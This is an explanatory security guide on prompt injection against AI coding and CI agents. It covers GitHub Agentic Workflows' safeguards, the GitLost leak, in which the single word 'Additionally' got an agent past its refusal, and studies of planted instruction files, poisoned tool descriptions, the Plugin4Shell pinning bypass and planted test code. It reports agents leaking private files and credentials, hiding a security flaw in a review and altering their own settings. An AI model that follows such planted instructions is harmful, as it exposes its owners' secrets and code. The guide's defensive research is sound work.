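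GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how a run proceeds:

1. The workflow checks the role of the person who triggered it. It also cleans the submitted text, for example by converting HTML tags and removing links to sites that the owner has not allowed.
2. The agent starts in a container with read-only permissions. Separate containers hold the credentials for the model and the connectors, and a firewall limits the agent to listed domains.
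3. When the agent wants to write, it can only add a request to a file. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.
4. After the agent finishes, a second agent without write permissions checks the requests for leaked secrets, harmful code and actions outside the task. If it finds a threat, the run normally stops there.
5. Separate jobs carry out the requests. Each has only the permissions for its kind of write, so the job that adds labels cannot change code.

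The owner declares which kinds of writes the agent can make, and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. Ordinary software enforces these limits and removes recognizable secrets and unwanted links. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, pull requests from forks do not start a workflow unless the owner allows it. Since June 2026, owners have been able to use the built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN` instead of storing a long-lived personal access token (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026).

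The product's GitHub page also lists a preview mode, which shows every write without carrying it out, and spending caps, which default to $10 per run and $50 per day for each workflow.

The check in step 4 is weaker than the separation of permissions. By default, the second agent uses the same AI engine as the first, so it may miss the same things. It also reads text that the attacker may have influenced. Neither protection covers jobs that the owner adds or write permissions that the owner grants directly, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

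### GitLost: a flaw in the product or too much access?

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that it named GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It then read the issue and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

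In a public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting. One item was a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted it as a public comment. The researchers used their own repositories, so no outside organization lost data.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, like Noma, treats this as a serious flaw in the product. GitHub's guardrails against such requests failed when the researchers added the word "Additionally". Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent refused the same instruction on its own. With the added word, the model treated the instruction as part of the task it was already doing.

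Developers who commented on Noma's demonstration blamed the configuration. MCP Directory's *GitLost* shows that the workflow's declared permissions were read-only and covered just one repository. The agent reached the private repository through a separate credential that the researchers had created and given to it. GitHub's documentation already advised owners to limit repository access to the minimum, so these developers saw no vulnerability.

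MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it is meant to test. GitLost's practical importance depends on how many organizations give such a credential to an agent that answers strangers. MCP Directory expects that some do but does not know how many.

GitHub made no public statement that would settle the dispute. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub did not answer questions from the news site The Register and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not issued a security advisory. GitHub's recommended measures include limiting each credential to one repository and having a person review outputs. This response fits the view that the owner's configuration was at fault.

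The broad credential was the decisive mistake, because no wording could have made the agent leak a private file it could not read. The product's other protections did not make up for it. The agent stayed within the workflow's limit of one comment, and MCP Directory points out that the rules for that comment covered the type of action but not whether its text came from another repository.

Noma's researchers started the workflow by assigning the issue themselves, although Noma claimed that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. That would be enough for any stranger to attack an organization that assigns new issues automatically. Elsewhere, a person would have to assign the issue first.

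### Testing attacks in real workflows

These cases show that attacks are possible, but each involves a particular set-up. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks systematically in real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository, adds the workflow and its secrets, and submits an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow, and GitInject checks what changed in the repository before deleting it.

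The study covers eleven attack scenarios and five workflows, which use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. It ran every scenario five times with each model it tested. All four providers were open to at least one high-severity attack in the tested configurations. Counting each pairing of an attack and a workflow separately, 15 of 23 worked with at least one model:

| Attacker's aim | Successful pairings | Example |
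|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 | The agent posts the job's access credential in its review |
| Mislead a review | 5 of 6 | The agent does not mention a security flaw |
| Discover private information | 1 of 3 | Cline's agent lists the owner's private repositories |
| Run up the bill | 4 of 4 | A very long pull request description causes a long, expensive run |

Isbarov and colleagues used the vendors' published example workflows, except that they switched Google's to `pull_request_target`, an option that Google documents with a security warning. Stealing Google's model key required this change, but stealing `GITHUB_TOKEN` and manipulating the reviews did not.

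### Why an unmerged instruction file was so dangerous

An attacker can put instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, or add an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md to the proposed changes. The table shows how many attacks worked by each route. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and two attacks on Cline's agent.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file in a pull request |
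|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The instruction file works better because the job copies the proposed version of the repository, including the attacker's file, onto the runner before the host looks for the project's guidance. The host finds the attacker's file where it expects that guidance and loads it before the review starts. The model then receives the text as instructions from the project's owner, although no maintainer has accepted it. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions does not prevent this, because the host has already given the text more authority than a description.

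Isbarov and colleagues checked this explanation by putting the same instruction in a pull request description and in an instruction file. An instruction meant to obtain Google's model key failed in all five runs with each of the three Gemini models when it was in the description, and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. In 10 of 14 comparisons across the seven models that followed instruction files, the attack worked from the file but failed from the description. The exact wording mattered little, as ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 all worked from the file and all failed from the description.

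A misleading file can be hard to notice because its instructions need not be obviously harmful. One pull request added a security module that compared secret values unsafely, along with a CLAUDE.md file containing instructions for the reviewer to leave such comparisons to a separate security team. Claude wrote in its review that the module handled the comparison properly, but it reported the flaw when the file was absent.

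Two of the instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also succeeded in all five runs on GitLab and on the AI platform Hugging Face, so the problem is not specific to GitHub. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. All these models are older than the current ones, and two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43%. The providers learned of the attacks before publication and may have changed their products since.

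### What simulated tests miss

Most earlier tests of prompt injection use simulated tools, which are cheaper and safer than real ones. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs, using combinations of an attack, a model and a task, which they call channels. Of the 69 channels they could run both live and in all three simulators, the attack succeeded live in 14.

| Simulator | Working attacks it missed | Failed attacks it predicted would work | Agreement with live runs |
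|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement with live runs only because most attacks failed in those runs, so predicting failure every time would be right for 55 of 69 channels. A team should therefore check how many working attacks a test finds as well as how often it is right.

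The simulators missed attacks that depend on what is on the runner. For example, GitHub's standard checkout step saves the job's access credential in the copy of the repository. An agent that reads the relevant setting on a real runner gets a working credential, but a simulated shell returns nothing. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred because it did not reproduce the sandbox and network limits that stop some attacks in practice.

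GitHub's rules for starting workflows can also determine whether an attack works. A model generated an attack scenario in which text in a failed test's output leads an agent to move a release tag, the label that marks a published version, to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account. The workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub omits a piece of information that the workflow checks first. Isbarov and colleagues dropped the scenario because an outsider could not use it. They add that none of the three simulators was designed for CI and that a simulator that modeled the runner would do better.

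### Countermeasures and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested each countermeasure against nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also ran five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to see how much useful work the agent could still do.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still work | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
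| Do not save the checkout credential | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, especially the shell | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine the first three measures | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine the first three and run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

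The first measure, which every project can use, is the one-line setting `persist-credentials: false`. It removes the credential that three of the attacks target. It does not protect the model provider's key, which is stored elsewhere, or prevent a misleading review.

Restricting the shell stops the tested credential thefts, including theft of the model key, but the agent can no longer do reviews that require running commands. The four attacks that mislead a review still work because they don't need commands. They succeed when the agent fails to mention something.

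Removing Markdown files removes the attacker's instruction file, but also legitimate documentation, so the agent can no longer check whether that documentation is up to date. Attacks in the pull request description still work. Some hosts also load commands or tools from other file types, such as TOML or Python, which a Markdown filter would miss. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes, but they warn that any list of dangerous files may be incomplete after the host's next release.

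The author filter stops all nine attacks in the set because they all come from outsiders. However, it also prevents the agent from reviewing any outsider's work, which may be the work the project most wants help with. It does not protect against a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged.

All nine attacks still work if the agent can't merge, since it can still leak a credential or write a misleading review. Maintainers should still remove its permission to merge, because a person then has to act on a misleading review before the code changes.

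Together, the first three measures still leave two attacks possible, the misleading description and the inflated bill. An attacker can easily repeat the inflated bill attack. A pull request description of the maximum length, 65,536 characters, cost the owner $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused. GitHub's default cap of $10 per run would not stop such a request, but the daily cap of $50 would stop the workflow after about 45 requests at $1.11 each. The agent would then skip legitimate submissions for the rest of that period.

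GitHub can also hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer declines, the agent never starts, so no attack can work. But approval does not make the run safer, so the maintainer needs to read the submission before approving the run.

### A design for triaging ticket 412

The maintainer of a triage agent can accept that some tickets will mislead the model and limit what it can do when that happens. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which an agent may have at most two parts of the lethal trifecta, and any ability to change things counts as a way to send data out. Triage requires reading untrusted input, and labeling a ticket counts as a change, so the agent should have no access to secrets and a separate job should apply the labels.

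With Agentic Workflows, the main settings for the CSV library could look like this:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, feature, question, import, export, possible-duplicate]
    max: 3
```

- `on` starts the workflow when someone files a ticket.
- `permissions` lets the agent's job read the code and tickets of this repository but change nothing.
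- `network` limits the agent to basic infrastructure, so it cannot open a website named in a ticket.
- `safe-outputs` allows up to three labels from a fixed list. The agent cannot post a comment, so it has no free text in which to leak anything.

The maintainer also has to let people without write access trigger the workflow and set the trust filter to admit their text. Otherwise, ticket 412 would never reach the agent. Relaxing these two checks removes some of the product's protection, so the limits on secrets and outputs are especially important here.

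The workflow and its instruction file should come only from the main branch. The triage job needs the ticket's text but does not need to check out an outsider's branch. It should not share a cache with the job that publishes releases, and the maintainer should not add a broader credential for convenience, as in GitLost.

When the user files ticket 412, the agent reads it, searches earlier tickets and requests the labels `bug` and `export`. Ordinary software confirms that both are on the list, and the write job adds them. If a hostile ticket misleads the agent, the worst it can do to the tracker is add wrong labels, which the maintainer can correct. The triage agent should not be able to add any label that starts another agent or counts as approval.

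Labels alone cannot show which older ticket a duplicate matches. The maintainer could add a small script that accepts a ticket number, checks that the ticket exists and posts a fixed sentence with a link. The product's standard protections would not cover this custom job, so the maintainer would have to review it separately. Closing the duplicate should remain the maintainer's decision.

The workflow also needs a budget. GitHub's sample cost report shows six triage runs for $2.57, or about $0.43 each. At that price, a daily cap of $5 would cover about 11 tickets. A stranger could use it up with a dozen junk tickets, and the maintainer would then have to sort the rest of that day's tickets by hand. Before going live, the maintainer can run the workflow in preview mode for a week and compare its labels with their own.

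A human needs to approve outsiders' code before it runs. The reporter of ticket 412 might attach a script that reproduces the bug, or open a pull request with a fix. The maintainer should read the code before approving the run, especially any changes to CI files, instruction files and test set-up. The tests should run in a job that has no stored secrets, uses a read-only credential and does not save the checkout credential. If an agent also reviews the pull request, it should load its instructions from the main branch and receive the proposed changes as text.

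## Using repositories, plugins and instruction files from others

The agent that labels ticket 412 has to read text written by strangers. A maintainer may also choose to give an agent outside material, for example by installing a connector or plugin, cloning a repository or opening a folder of downloads. This material can be more dangerous than a ticket comment because the host may load it as instructions or run it as a program.

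### Connectors that mislead the model

Once a tool's description is in the context, it can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. Suppose the maintainer installs a connector that checks CSV files. Its one tool takes a file name and an optional note. The connector's developer could write in the tool's description that the model should copy the project's `.env` file into the note. If the model complied, the developer would receive the project's passwords through an ordinary tool call. The developer could also use the description to instruct the model to add a link to every comment it posts through the ticket tracker's connector.

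A maintainer who approves the connector after seeing only the tool's name would miss the extra sentence. Reading the description once isn't enough either, because it may be different the next time the client fetches the tool list. A host that stores approvals only by tool name will not prompt for approval again when the description changes. The operator of a hosted connector can change both its code and its descriptions without the maintainer installing anything.

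A local connector is a program that runs with the user's permissions, so it can cause harm without misleading the model. The host starts it with a command from a configuration file, so anyone who can change that command can run a program on the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that OX Security found several ways to do this, including prompt injection in coding editors such as Windsurf. OX traces the problem to MCP's official development kits, which can pass a user's input to the command without checking it. Any application that starts local connectors therefore has to control who can set the command.

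### What pinning a plugin should guarantee

A plugin is a package of additions to a coding agent, such as skills, connector settings and hooks. Hooks are commands that the host runs automatically at certain points in a session. Developers usually find plugins through a marketplace, a catalog that lists where to download each one, often a Git repository.

The owner of a plugin's repository can change the plugin after someone has reviewed it, and may not be the original developer. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions earlier research in which the company found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that outsiders could hijack by taking over the skills' repositories.

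Pinning should prevent such a change from reaching users. The marketplace records the 40-character hash identifying the commit that someone reviewed, and the agent should install exactly that commit. Pinning does not show that the review was thorough, and it does not cover anything the plugin downloads when it runs.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR, which sells security products for agent add-ons, published a way to bypass pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned commit but did not check which commit they received.

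A Git branch can have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. The owner of a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned hash and make it the default. Git would then use the branch instead of the commit, and the agent would install the branch's code while reporting the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar weakness involving a different branch name.

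As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, one added line fixes the problem: after the download, the agent compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares the vendors' responses as of 27 September:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, but the release notes do not mention the fix |
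| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in the changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix, and Digital Matters found none in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the program for most users and will not fix it |

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a developer who already has the plugin does not have to do anything. But the attacker must first control the plugin's repository. The hash trick also requires a code host that allows such branch names. According to AIR, limiting a marketplace to GitHub would effectively block it, though not the version that affects Gemini CLI.

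A developer can perform the missing check by hand. Run in the plugin's folder, this command prints the hash of the installed commit, which should match the one in the marketplace:

```
git rev-parse HEAD
```

Companies can also choose plugins centrally. GitHub lets administrators distribute plugins, including hooks and connectors that are always on, to all their users of Copilot's command-line program (GitHub, 2026). Developers then don't have to judge each plugin themselves, but if an administrator chooses a bad one, every user gets it.

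### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious JavaScript package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempted installation to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

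A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose the file's name. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, cites tests in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox allowed this by default and showed only a download notification, while Brave asked first. Forever Security reproduced this method, but it is not known whether the attacker used it. The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder, perhaps to tidy it.

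*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes tests in which researchers gave Codex the attacker's file. Codex loads an AGENTS.md only from folders it trusts, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task it was given. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the package that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

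The change to the settings added a connector whose start command installed the package. These settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the command again, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not remove the connector.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with an instruction to send model requests through what looked like a company gateway but was a server they controlled. Each request includes the user's login credential, which an attacker could steal this way. Claude Code followed the instruction in about half of the attempts. The two success rates come from different files with different aims, so they are not a fair comparison of the agents. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) adds that, since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md.

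Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, says that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. In the same report, it says that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents at all, so it is unclear what the first figure counts.

The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow instruction files. But a host could show the user any new instruction file before loading it and refuse to let the agent change its own connectors or network settings. Until hosts do this, developers should start agents only in project folders whose contents they know.

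### Repositories that look clean

A repository can be dangerous even if a reviewer finds nothing harmful in its files. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration with Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty program. The demonstration showed how a clean-looking repository could expose an agent to prompt injection, put credentials at risk and open a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the developer's machine.

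A file review can miss an attack because set-up steps often download code from elsewhere. The repository may contain only an ordinary-looking install command, while the harmful code is in a package or on a website. The owner of that package or website can also serve harmless code during the review and replace it later.

Agents install such packages at real companies. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a test involving llms.txt, a file that websites use to provide information to AI systems. Researchers found 120 sites whose files named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and published packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents included Claude,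 Codex and Hermes.

A repository can also contain symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere on the computer. An agent that edits what looks like a project file may then change a file outside the project. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the security company Wiz found this problem, which it named GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

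Having an agent inspect the repository first exposes that agent to the same material, so it needs a sandbox too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports an attack on Claude Code and Codex when they review untrusted code.

### How often agents run planted code

In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured how the user's request affects the risk. They planted code in 20 real Python, JavaScript, C and Java repositories. If run, the code would read a system file and send it to a test server, and an attack counted as successful if the file arrived. Everything ran in isolated containers, and the agents could act without asking for approval.

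The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. It combined the 20 repositories with four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of skills and rules, and two ways of hiding the code, for 1,920 runs. The task made the biggest difference:

| Task | Location of the planted code | Attack success | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
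| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |

The alert rate is the share of runs in which the agent explicitly identified the planted code as suspicious, warned the user about it or refused to run it. GPT-4o classified each run from its record. In a sample of 192 runs, GPT-4o and human reviewers both found 20 alerts, but their labels differed on six runs.

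In at least 90% of the bug-fixing runs, the agent neither leaked the file nor noticed anything wrong. Attacks in these runs mostly failed because the agent did not run the planted code, not because it recognized the danger.

Adding security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success was 22.3% with the rules and 25.5% without them, a difference that could be chance. In some runs, the agent gave its warning only after the code had sent the file.

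Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents see set-up files as something to check and test files as something to run. In the JavaScript library axios, for example, Codex noticed a suspicious install step during set-up, but when asked to run the tests, it read and ran the planted test file without comment.

### How the wording changed the outcome

To find realistic wordings, Zhu and colleagues collected requests that developers had posted on social media and grouped them by style. They then had a model rewrite each task in three of these styles:

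| Wording | Attack success | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% |
| Very short and indirect | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% |

After adjustment for the task and the skills, only the very short requests differed significantly from the baseline. The study gives two conflicting explanations. One is that the agent explores more and discovers the planted code, and the other is that it does less and never reaches it. The second fits the data better, because short requests did not lead to more alerts. In one keyboard-software project, the baseline request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, while the short one led to 37 tool calls and two test commands. Writing short, vague requests is therefore not a useful defense, since the agent avoids some attacks only by doing less of the work.

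### Comparing agents and models

Zhu and colleagues also tested three other combinations of agent and model. These are the results for running tests with the baseline wording and no added skills:

| Configuration | Attack success | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

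Each row measures a whole configuration, including the host's instructions, its tools and how long it keeps working. The difference between the first and last rows therefore doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 resists these attacks much better than GPT-5.4, which did about as well as Sonnet when it ran in OpenCode. To compare the models alone, researchers would have to run both in the same host.

An agent that does less of its task has fewer chances to run the planted code. In the study, without added skills, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of all tasks, OpenCode completed 20.6% and Claude Code completed none. Claude Code's result suggests that many runs ended early or that the scoring failed, and either would make the low success rate of attacks on Claude Code harder to interpret.

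Each row in the table is also based on only 34 to 40 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 66% for Codex with GPT-5.4, and from 5% to 26% for Claude Code. All these models are older than the current ones.

### Before adopting a connector or opening a repository

Suppose the person who reported ticket 412 links to a repository that reproduces the bug and recommends a connector for checking CSV files. The maintainer can take these steps before using either with an agent:

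1. **Verify the publisher.** The maintainer should find the connector through the official website of the service it connects to, not through a link in a ticket or a package name that an agent suggests. A recent change of owner is a reason to look more closely. A high number of GitHub stars proves little, because people can buy fake ones.
2. **Pin the version and check it.** For a plugin, the maintainer records the full commit hash and compares it with the installed one. For a local connector, the configuration should name an exact version instead of "latest". Nobody can pin a hosted connector this way, so the maintainer has to trust its operator and limit its credential.
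3. **Read what the model will read.** This includes tool descriptions, skills and instruction files. The maintainer should also read the commands in hooks and set-up scripts. Saving a copy of the tool descriptions makes later changes easy to find, and any change should require a new approval.
4. **Start in a sandbox without credentials.** Installing packages usually requires network access, so nothing worth stealing should be inside. The maintainer can then turn off the network before running the tests.
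5. **Inspect the settings afterward.** The maintainer should look for new connectors or hooks, a changed address for the model provider and disabled approval prompts. Codex keeps its main settings in `~/.codex/config.toml`. The maintainer should open the files in an ordinary editor, because an agent that has followed hostile instructions may give a false report.

For step 3, these commands list common instruction and settings files in a cloned repository, then any symbolic links:

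```
git ls-files | grep -E '(AGENTS|CLAUDE|GEMINI|SKILL)\.md$|\.mcp\.json$'
git ls-files | grep -E '(^|/)\.(claude|codex|cursor|gemini)/'
git ls-files -s | grep '^120000'
```

They only print names and do not run anything from the repository. The list is incomplete because each host has its own files and may add more. It also cannot reveal harmful code in an ordinary test file, so step 4 is necessary even when the list is empty.

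If the settings have changed unexpectedly, the maintainer should stop the run and revoke credentials, as after any other mistake, and also restore the settings from a known good copy. If the agent also ran an unknown program, restoring the settings is not enough, because the program may have changed other parts of the system. Reinstalling the machine or discarding the sandbox is then safer than trying to find every change.

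For ticket 412, the maintainer can avoid most of this work. A two-line text file is enough to reproduce the bug, so the agent doesn't need to open the reporter's repository or use the recommended connector.
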